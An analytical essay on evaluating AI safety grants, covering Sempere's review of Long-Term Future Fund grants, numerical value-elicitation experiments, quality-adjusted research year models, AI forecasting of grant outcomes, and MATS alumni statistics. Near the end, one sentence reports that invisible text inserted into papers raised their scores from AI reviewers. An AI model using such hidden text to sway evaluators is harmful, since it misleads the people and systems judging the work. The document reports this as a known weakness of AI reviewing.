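Ozzie Gooen, whose forecasting project had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round, suggested the review. By the time Sempere carried it out, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the last two being forums where people in the field often post their work. He consulted few other people and did not have the grantees' applications.

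Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. Gooen's was probably one of them, but the published version does not list them. Sempere also declined to judge grants that people had told him about without expecting an evaluation. This was fair to those people, but it meant he skipped some of the grants he knew most about.

He sorted the other 23 grants into five categories:

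| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| In line with expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Too little evidence to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 |

When a reader asked what "expected" meant, the reviewer explained that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose given in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

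### How missing information changes the success rate

If the first two categories count as successes, the success rate depends heavily on what happened to the six grants with very little information:

| Assumption about the six grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Leave them out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

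Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40% without showing how he calculated it. The closest figure in the table is 41%, the six grants' share of the money. Their share of the money is larger than their share of the number of grants because they averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

Leaving out the six grants gives an accurate success rate only if failures are as easy to find as successes. Failures are probably harder to find, because people rarely announce them. Suppose half of 20 grants succeed, and a reviewer finds evidence about nine of the ten successes but only six of the ten failures. The reviewer would calculate a success rate of 60% (nine of 15) when the true rate is 50%.

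Assuming that all six failed would also be wrong. Sempere at first leaned towards treating silence as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. Some safety researchers also deliberately keep their results private, as MIRI did with most of its later research. If two of the six grants succeeded, the overall success rate would be 57%. Asking all six grantees what they had done would have narrowed the range much more than any such guess, though they had reason to describe their work favourably.

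A more basic problem is that the categories measure success against expectations, so a workshop that goes better than planned counts as much as a research breakthrough. Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which one reader reasonably took as a sign that the fund had predicted its grantees' success fairly well. But the expectations may have been low.

The success rate is therefore a poor test of hits-based giving. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. Another reader's first reaction was that the fund had too many successes and was being too cautious. Readers can't tell from the table whether either view is right, because a single grant could account for 99% of the total impact. Numerical estimates of value, which Sempere has also tried, could at least express such differences in impact between grants.

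The review's observations about who did well are more useful. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better. Those who ran conferences and workshops generally delivered what they promised. Individuals with a clear research plan also mostly did well, though Sempere acknowledged that hindsight might have made failed plans look less clear to him. A funder who chose grantees on past experience alone would favour people who could afford to work unpaid first.

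Someone who read the private version found few surprises in it and thought regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of the results. The fund's managers may therefore have learned less from the review than donors who did not follow the field did.

The review also contains little about counterfactual impact. After the April 2019 round, one reader had estimated that neither individual donors nor larger funders would have found and funded 20 of the 23 grants the fund recommended (the fund itself did not pay for two of the 23). Only the fund knew who the rejected applicants were, so only it could check this estimate against what happened to them.

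### Robert Miles's videos

Sempere published his assessments of only two grants. One was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected.

Nine videos at 107,000 views each total 963,000 views. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, although $78,000 divided by 963,000 is closer to 8 cents. But Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so he might have made some of the videos without the grant. If he would have made six of the nine anyway, the grant led to only three more, and each additional view cost 24 cents. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap.

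Whether it was cheap depends on what the viewers did next. Sempere thought the deciding question was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and he could not answer it. The view counts are equally consistent with two very different results. If one view in 100,000 brings in a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, the $78,000 produced nearly ten researchers at a cost of about $8,000 each. If the rate is one in a million, it produced about one, at a cost of $81,000 per researcher.

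Some anecdotal evidence comes from the discussion of *Review of past grants* (2024), a later critique of the fund, where one participant knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. But those people may have watched earlier videos, or might have found the subject another way. A survey of new researchers could show how often they mention Miles, but it would rely on their guesses about what they would have done without him.

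The other published assessment was of a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow run by Vyacheslav Matyuhin. Sempere asked Matyuhin about it and relied largely on his answer, partly because the centre's website was in Russian. Matyuhin reported that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but he thought the case for the centre's impact was about as strong as it had been three years earlier, so the rating mainly reflects the centre's survival.

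### The fund's own evaluations

The head of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum users rated highly enough, whatever its conclusions. In 2023 the fund was planning to work with outside groups to evaluate grants, particularly those that paid people to learn the skills for safety work. It hoped to share results within a few months.

In the 2024 discussion of *Review of past grants*, a fund manager wrote that the fund had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results. The manager did not say whether the evaluators had done poor work or reached unwelcome conclusions. The fund does not appear to have published the evaluations, so donors could not judge for themselves.

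The critique concerned a $100,000 grant in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games to make and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that does not resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no trace of the game online. The fund manager mainly responsible for the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he would probably not make it again. He pointed out that most early software projects fail, and that the fund made the grant when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find.

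Hits-based giving is a good defence of funding a game that few people play, because popularity is hard to predict, but a weaker defence of funding one that is never released. One participant argued that a fund should rarely pay for digital content and receive almost none of it. The fund could have paid in stages as the developer reached agreed milestones, and a manager said the fund would probably try this for a similar grant. But agreeing on milestones could double the time needed to assess an application.

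The fund required progress reports every six months and could sometimes recover grant money. The same manager was reluctant to recover money over poor progress unless both sides had agreed in advance what satisfactory progress meant. The manager believed that the developer had worked the promised hours, but donors could not check this because the reports were private.

Even a finished game might have been hard to evaluate. Participants in the discussion compared it with an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which drew more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One participant thought the earlier game had almost no traceable long-term impact, but the manager who had backed the Lone Pine grant knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it.

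The critic reported finding many other disappointing grants, some worse, but published no list. A single bad example is weak evidence about a fund that made hundreds of risky grants. Sempere's sample is much better evidence because he started with every grant from two rounds rather than looking for failures.

Participants also argued about what a proper evaluation would cost. One suggested that 2% of a $1 million annual budget, saved over three years, would provide $60,000, enough to pay a competent reviewer for four to six months. The fund could have afforded more, since it was spending about $1 million a month in spring 2023. Another participant thought 2–8% of the budget would be reasonable but doubted that funders would want to pay it.

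Meanwhile, outsiders had less information. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained that the fund was making more grants with limited staff time and would probably describe most future ones in a single sentence. Grantees could also opt out of public reports, and between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who had received $1.41 million in total did so. Anyone repeating Sempere's review on these later grants would often not know what the fund had hoped to achieve.

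The managers announced in 2026 that they would close the fund. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that they retired its name partly because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If so, a review of their old grants would still be useful, because some of those people are now choosing grants through Lightcone Commons, where donors decide which evaluators' judgement to follow.

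EA Funds has started the Transformative AI Fund with a new team and promised to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. The reports will include information on impact and explanations of selected grants. Private grants will appear only in the totals. The first reports can include little about results because most of the projects will have only just begun.

### Giving What We Can's assessments

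Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more and advises them on where to donate, assessed how well the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants. It describes its method in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. Its researchers requested information from a fund, identified the questions most likely to change their recommendation, and asked the fund to comment on them. They then investigated until they thought they could justify a decision. They spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

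They recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and gave it half the budget of their own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. They thought it had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more funding. But they wanted it to respond faster to applicants. They also wanted it to keep better records of its reasoning, which would have made later evaluations easier too.

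Giving What We Can judged the fund against the alternatives. It knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, but it had examined only two funds in this area. One reader had assumed from Giving What We Can's recommendations that the fund's work was comparable to GiveWell's. A former Giving What We Can researcher replied that a donor who was very worried about AI might reasonably prefer the fund even if its evaluations were less rigorous. That is a fair answer, but donors can make this choice only if they know how much weaker the evidence is.

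The other half of the money went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) thought Longview's processes needed less improvement, but could not tell which fund would do more good with an extra dollar. The equal split therefore reflects uncertainty more than a finding that they were equally good. Townsend expected the Long-Term Future Fund to support more projects that would otherwise go unfunded, while donations to Longview's fund were more likely to replace money from other funders.

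Townsend also writes that the researchers were limited in what they could judge, because they had no deep expertise in catastrophic risks and experts often disagreed about whether a grant was even beneficial. The researchers also had a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund were part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

Townsend compared the results of one older Longview grant with Longview's forecasts and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Such checks were rare, and the recommendations are based mostly on how the funds made decisions. Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists a new assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund among its next priorities, two years after the first. The fund announced its closure the following year.

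### Publishing verdicts on individuals

Unlike Giving What We Can, which mainly judged institutions, Sempere had to decide whether to publish negative evaluations of individual people. *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2021) lists five options, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only a summary. He published the summary and two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of a person whose permission he had asked. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

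Donors could have seen from the full version which kinds of project disappointed him and whether they agreed with his standards, and people who knew the projects could have corrected his mistakes. The totals alone don't show whether another reviewer would have chosen the same 11 successes. The disagreements among MIRI's reviewers suggest that a second reviewer might well have judged some of the grants differently.

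But a mistake can harm a grantee much more than it harms donors. Suppose a reviewer rates 17 people and gets two wrong, calling one success a failure and one failure a success. The errors cancel out, so donors still get the right success rate, but employers and other funders who search for the successful researcher's name can find a public record of failure. This is especially harmful early in a career, when a person has few other results to point to. Sempere's quick search could easily have led to such mistakes, since some grantees with no visible results had produced work.

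Even an accurate verdict can harm a grantee unfairly if readers treat a failed project as proof of low ability. Sempere thought most of the grantees had taken risky bets that were worth taking. If a funder expects most of its projects to fail, one failure is weak evidence that the grantee lacks ability.

Fear of a public failure could also discourage the projects a hits-based funder most wants. Suppose a researcher can choose between a safe project with a 90% chance of a result worth 1 unit and a risky one with a 10% chance of a result worth 20. The funder prefers the risky project because it is worth 2 units on average, compared with 0.9 for the safe one. The researcher may prefer the safe project if a published failure would make the next grant harder to get.

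Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens among safety researchers. The 52 grantees who opted out of public reports are weak evidence of such fear, because people had other reasons for wanting privacy. One participant in a discussion of those grants suspected that some did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism, particularly early in their careers.

Keeping evaluations private does not fully protect grantees either. The fund already published most names and amounts, so a critic could search for embarrassing cases, as *Review of past grants* did. That review chose the game developer because the developer was a company rather than an individual, but another critic might be less considerate. A careful review of every grant would at least show whether a notorious failure was typical.

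A funder could instead publish grades for its grantmakers, who have chosen to spend other people's money and have more influence than the grantees. But this would not always protect individual grantees. Helen Toner, for example, wrote the explanation for only one of the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grants, so a grade for that choice would also be a grade for the grantee.

A better compromise would be to have a second reviewer rate the same grants independently, then publish the totals and how often the two reviewers agreed. Donors would learn how reliable the ratings were without seeing a verdict on any individual. The reviewers could also let grantees correct factual errors before publication. Sempere worried that seeking responses would add a lot of work, but a short request for corrections would have meant only 23 emails, and he might have learned from the replies what happened to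 the six grants he could not judge.

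## Putting numbers on the value of research

Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund counted successes without measuring their size. In two other projects, he tried to estimate how much more one piece of work is worth than another.

Alignment research has no agreed unit of value comparable to a life saved. Relative estimates avoid the need for one. A judge estimates how many times more valuable one piece of research is than another, and an analyst combines these estimates into a single scale.

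### A scale for three papers

Suppose a judge thinks paper A is 3 times as valuable as paper B, and B is 4 times as valuable as paper C. These answers imply that A is 12 times as valuable as C. But when asked to compare A and C directly, the judge says A is 48 times as valuable.

The usual way to reconcile 12 and 48 is the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 24. It gives the same ratio however the analyst words the question, while the ordinary average does not. The average of 12 and 48 is 30, but if the judge had said that C is worth 1/12 or 1/48 as much as A, the average would be about 1/19, making A worth about 19 times as much as C.

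Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, gave one item a value of 1 and worked out the others from the chains of comparisons that led to it, using only chains that rose or fell in value at every step. This makes the result depend on which item he chose. A reader suggested placing all the items on a logarithmic scale at once, in the positions that best fit the answers. For the three papers, the methods give these values:

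| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, starting from C | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Geometric mean, starting from A | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Best fit on a logarithmic scale | 30 | 6.3 | 1 |

Changing only the starting point doubles the value of B. The best fit avoids this problem by spreading the inconsistency evenly, but no formula can identify which of the three answers was the mistake. The judge would have to reconsider them to find it.

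A judge can also give a range, such as "A is 5 to 50 times as valuable as B", meaning there is a 90% chance that the true figure is in that range. Analysts usually assume that the judge is as likely to overestimate by a given factor as to underestimate by it. The central estimate is then the geometric mean of the two ends, about 16.

### Fifteen documents

In his first experiment, Sempere asked six researchers whose judgement he respected to compare the value of 15 documents, ranging from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they entered a single number for the ratio of the documents' values. The app prevented circular rankings but allowed inconsistent ratios. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task, and they did not discuss it as a group.

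The researchers ranked the documents fairly similarly but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. The most valuable document was worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable in Fin Moorhouse's estimates, and about 4 trillion times as much in Gavin Leech's.

A very wide range of values may be reasonable. One commenter defended valuing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at 100 billion times a stub of a wiki page, estimating that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, dealt with a question 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points. But each of those figures is a rough guess, and their errors multiply too.

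The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one document was worth 400 times as much as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Leech took particular care to be consistent and usually was, but the ratio between two of his values was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because participants interpreted the question differently. Sempere had not specified whether "value" meant counterfactual impact, Shapley value or total value, and some participants were confused. Two people could agree about Shannon's importance but give very different numbers if only one subtracted what other scientists would soon have discovered anyway.

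Sempere had hoped to treat the group's average as roughly true and have forecasters predict it for new projects. The results made him more sceptical, and he suggested that the exercise might be "garbage in, garbage out". He also guessed that funders' preferences were just as inconsistent. He had not tested any funders, but he expected the six researchers to influence several million dollars of grants between them.

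### Nine grants from 2018

Later that year, Sempere applied the method to real grants and added a discussion (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, 2022). His six judges were friends and colleagues who knew something about AI safety, and four of them had taken part in the first experiment. They assessed all nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce the risk from AI. This time he specified that they should judge counterfactual impact, with hindsight.

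The judges first compared pairs of grants in the app, this time giving ranges. They then compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 points of value among them. The process took most judges two to three hours.

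Five judges used both methods, which produced 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 pairs, a judge's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, so at least one must have missed the true value. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, this would have happened in at most 20% of pairs, or about nine. The judges were therefore probably overconfident, whatever the grants were worth.

Flaws in the experiment may explain part of this result. Sempere did not make clear whether a range should cover a grant's possible results or only the judge's uncertainty about its average result, which would be narrower. His calculations also used geometric means, which do not work with negative numbers, even though some judges thought a grant might have done harm. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, where people often disagree about whether a grant was good or bad.

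Many judges gave most of the value to one grant. Before the discussion, one judge assigned 71% of the total value to a grant of about $430,000, roughly a tenth of the money, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. The next most valuable grant, a scholarship for two researchers, got 21%. Most of the judges considered several grants nearly worthless. Hits-based giving predicts this pattern, but the judges already knew the theory and may have expected to see it.

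After the discussion, the judges' ranges mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, all six did, from the narrowest (48 to 90) to the widest (0.1 to 1,000). But a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other, and another judge, whose range was −16 to 54, was not sure that the grant had done any good. One judge's range for a fellowship programme, 250 to 320, did not include that judge's own central estimate of 35.

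It is also hard to tell how much the discussion changed the judges' estimates. The judges accidentally gave averages before it and medians after it, and one of them only read the notes. Sempere considers their agreement weak evidence of accuracy, because they could have learned relevant facts from one another or yielded to social pressure. They had also read a briefing that included some of his opinions about the grants. He proposed that a separate group value the same grants independently, but nobody appears to have done this.

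The experiment took 20 to 40 hours of work in total, or about three to five hours per grant, so staff time was not the main obstacle. Sempere estimated that the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could evaluate the 300 to 1,000 grants he thought effective altruist funders made each year.

### Multiplying the steps to impact

For important decisions, Sempere recommends a slower method: estimating each step between a grant and lower risk. He illustrated it with GovAI, the Oxford group. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the British developer. He also assumed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

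Multiplying these figures gives 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0016, so GovAI would reduce the risk by 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reports 0.08 points, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, he got 0.52 points. But the ranges he lists imply an average of about 0.06 points if the quantities are independent.

Readers can find these errors because Sempere wrote down every step, which is his main argument for the method. His conclusion also holds despite them. He used another researcher's estimate that donors should pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. At that price, even a reduction of 0.06 points would be worth at least $600 million, far more than GovAI's budget.

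The conclusion depends much more on the improvement of five percentage points. Sempere based this figure mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, held a senior role in strategy and governance at DeepMind. He could imagine a better estimate being below 0.5 points or above 5. Dafoe's appointment is good evidence that GovAI's ideas could reach a frontier lab, but it does not show that they changed the lab's decisions, or that DeepMind would not have hired him anyway. One reader also objected that the calculation left out GovAI's most important contribution, bringing more people into the field.

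### Valuing everything in researchers

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a larger survey, in which a blogger asked readers with experience in alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher from a training programme. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median respondent thought that $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each. Answers varied widely, and the blogger recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

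The medians implied that improving US government policy on AI by five percentage points was worth about $8 million, or 13 technical academics. One commenter found this implausibly low, given that the government can make binding rules for the leading AI companies, and thought the respondents overrated their own community. Another replied that "5%" was so badly defined that any clarification would greatly change the answer.

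The blogger gave more weight to experienced or trusted respondents, which made little difference to the results. This suggests that novices didn't distort them, but experts and novices could share the same bias. A reader who analysed the raw data found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and the same was true of outreach and technical research. The answers therefore seem to reflect real opinions, though those opinions could still be wrong.

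### The Center for AI Safety's research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs training programmes and events, published models of how much research such programmes produce per dollar, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist at peak productivity and of average ability for the machine learning community. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the effort to make AI models resistant to inputs designed to fool them.

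The model adjusts for any departure from this standard. A professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. The formula for one participant, over the 60 years after the programme starts, is:

QARYs = job weight × ability × the sum over time of (hours worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it. Suppose ten undergraduates take a course that costs $200,000 in total. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and those who do will work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the course, none of them would have done anything relevant to safety. Ignoring the other adjustments, the course produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

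With all the adjustments, the Center's models give these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Competition to detect trojans (harmful behaviours hidden in a model) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
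| *Comparison: a talented scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Safety group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Comparison: a talented doctoral student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The comparison rows also depend on generous assumptions. One scientist produces 84 QARYs in a year because the model treats that person as ten times as able as the average researcher and the work on trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100, and a small discount for time and productivity reduces that to 84.

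The analysis of student programmes shows how each group of assumptions changes the number of QARYs per $1 million:

| Assumptions included so far | Atlas | Summer course | University group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Plus likely careers | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Plus ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

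The time discount has a particularly large effect. The model treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, so one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. The Center argues that early work can shape a young field, but someone who thinks the best safety research will require more advanced AI models could reasonably value later work more. The university group ranks first among the student programmes at a very high discount rate and joint last at a very low one.

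Relevance is even more contentious. According to the Center, plausible views about which research matters could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of 1,000. People who had worked on the programmes estimated how participants' research had changed, and the Center combined these estimates with its own opinions about which research matters. It calls the assumptions in general "first-pass guesses", many of them made after only a moment's thought.

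The social event shows how much can depend on such guesses. Its cost, at about $15 per person, implies about 350 guests, each accounting for roughly 0.4 QARYs on average. Yet the Center's rough headcount included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The estimate comes from assuming that the event made guests' later research very slightly more relevant for years, and from giving professors a high weight. The event would still match the talented scientist in QARYs per dollar if its effect were 170 times smaller. But it would have produced no QARYs if it changed nobody's research, and the Center had no survey of guests to rule this out.

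The Center also had a stake in the results. It commissioned the models, ran the summer course and the three conference programmes, and set the relevance assigned to the research that its own competition promoted. All three conference programmes ranked above the talented scientist, so a donor who saw only the ranking might conclude that the Center was an exceptionally good place to give.

Some evidence suggests that the Center was not deliberately promoting itself. It published its code and a poor result for its own summer course, 19 QARYs per $1 million. It also tried to favour outside programmes where it was very uncertain, although it had not been able to discuss the Atlas assumptions with that programme's main organisers. But its estimates could still be biased unintentionally, because it judged an event's effect partly from the impressions of the people who ran it, and they are likely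 to notice the guests it inspired.

### Estimates made with AI

AI models can now make estimates like these far more cheaply than people can. Manifund has used Anthropic's Claude to rank grants, and in summer 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried AI forecasting on 18 funding proposals, mostly from AI safety groups. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports that forecasts for three donation sizes per project cost $57 in total.

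For each proposal, FutureSearch chose an observable sign of uptake and forecast whether it would happen by the end of 2028. The tool took into account that other donors might step in if the user gave nothing. The difference between the two chances below is therefore an estimate of the donation's counterfactual effect on uptake:

| Project | Sign of uptake | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
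|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 legislators from major democracies outside the US back its campaigns | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its method for verifying AI training | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| Abram Demski's alignment research | Two safety groups or researchers adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
| Transluce | Two frontier labs or government institutes report using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
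| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

Such forecasts distinguish the quality of a project from the value of giving it more money. For example, other people seem quite likely to build on Timaeus's methods, but a donation would barely change that. Donors still cannot rank the projects by these figures, because the signs of uptake differ in their benefits and in how hard they are to achieve. Uptake also does not always reduce risk.

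FutureSearch checked the main facts behind three of the forecasts and compared the forecasts with those of another AI agent, Claude Code. The two gave Transluce similar chances without a donation, 21% and 25%. Claude Code gave ControlAI 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, partly because it accepted the campaign's own count of its supporters. It gave GPAI Policy Lab 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 11%, because it found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's tool had missed. That 17-point difference is slightly larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected $2.47 million to add.

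FutureSearch is confident in its forecasts because its tool has beaten leading AI agents on thousands of other questions. That is useful evidence of general skill, though it comes from the company selling the tool. The outcomes in 2028 will be a better test, but only of the forecasts for the funding each project actually receives.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares AI judgements of research proposals with people's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The team built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and was strongly confident.

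Other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. Some models changed their answers considerably when the team reversed the order of the proposals. The test measures agreement with experienced researchers, who had not seen whether any of the proposals worked, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

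The experiment is also a better test of discussion than Sempere's, because it compares each researcher with the pair who had talked separately. Baig and colleagues found that agreement across pairs was 53% before discussion and 49% after it, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Discussion may therefore help people recognise when they have good reason to be confident. But when one group agrees after talking, as Sempere's judges did, another group might still disagree with it.

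AI models also share some of their mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found that different models' scores for the same proposals had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another, but only 0.22 with human reviewers' scores. If these figures are typical, averaging the scores of any number of similar models could raise the correlation with reviewers to at most about 0.38.

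AI scores that correlate only modestly with experts' scores can still be useful. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 2,267 British grant applications and found that individual scores were inaccurate, but averaged and ranked scores correlated positively with experts' scores. It concludes that AI could help identify the weakest applications or replace one human reviewer, but not the final panel. However, applicants may learn to exploit such systems. *Just Ask the Model* (2026) cites an experiment in which inserting invisible text into papers raised their scores from AI reviewers.

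### Rankings and ratios

Defenders of numerical estimates argue that funders already compare the value of research whenever they choose one grant over another. Writing the numbers down lets other people see where they disagree and which trade-offs a decision implies. Moorhouse and Leech ranked the documents fairly similarly, so without numbers they might never have discovered how differently they judged the gaps in value between them.

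Critics reply that a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. One commenter on Sempere's first experiment had very little intuition about the value of research without thinking deeply about it, because the value often depends on a single event, such as whether a report changed one funder's decision. Averaging the judges' estimates also doesn't remove any bias they share, a particular worry here because Sempere's judges were his friends and colleagues.

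The experiments support the defenders' claim that numbers expose disagreement, but they give little reason to trust the numbers themselves. Judges' rankings are more reliable than their ratios. Rankings may be enough for a funder choosing the best few proposals of similar cost. But a funder needs the ratios to decide whether a project deserves $1 million or $10 million, or to put its evaluators' values directly into a formula for dividing money, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

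Ratios can still help when the differences are large enough. Suppose an estimate multiplies four independent inputs, and the judge is 90% sure of each to within a factor of three. The judge can then be 90% sure of the result to within a factor of nine. For the ratio between two such estimates, the range widens to a factor of 22, so one grant would have to look about 22 times as good as another before the judge could be 95% sure it was better. Gaps that large are plausible between a highly successful grant and a failed one, but not between two ordinary grants. Since Sempere's judges gave ranges that were too narrow, the true threshold is probably higher.

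Comparisons between similar projects are safer because some of the errors cancel out. The Center's final adjustments, including its time discount, cut the estimates for both the stipends and the summer course by a factor of about 50, so they hardly affected which looked better. The discount matters much more when comparing students, whose research lies years ahead, with professors who are already working.

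Funders can also use explicit models to decide what to investigate next. The Center's modellers wanted future evaluations to compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who had not taken part. The social event's place at the top of the table depends on a guess that such a study would test.

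## Training programmes: what they report and what an outside evaluator found

Funders of alignment research also spend heavily on training researchers. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks, gave away over $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, explains why in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety roughly doubles their own lifetime impact. Funding training also avoids committing to one line of research, because researchers can change topic when the evidence changes.

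A funder can look up a graduate's job in minutes. Research is harder to judge, and the experts who read MIRI's papers disagreed about what they were worth. But a head count ignores differences in what people achieve. The Center for AI Safety tries to account for these differences with quality-adjusted research years, which are based mostly on guesses.

### MATS and its 80%

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now has 527 alumni. In its 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving presents MATS as an early bet that succeeded, and repeats the programme's report that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving also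 discloses in the letter that the chief executive's wife took a job at MATS in December 2025.

MATS has used its 80% figure for different groups of alumni. When recruiting for summer 2026, it wrote that about 80% of alumni worked "directly" in AI safety or security. For the autumn round, it gave 80% for alumni who had graduated before 2025. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, since they need time to find jobs, but it makes the two figures hard to compare.

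A similar figure from 2024 is better documented. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 people who did not reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

The 78% also combines the 49% who had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do) with the 29% who did alignment research independently. Independent researchers often live on grants. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, wrote in a response to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that 63% of past MATS fellows had applied for funding to continue their research and that 85% of those had received it. A funder that counts independent researchers as successes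 may partly be counting its own later grants.

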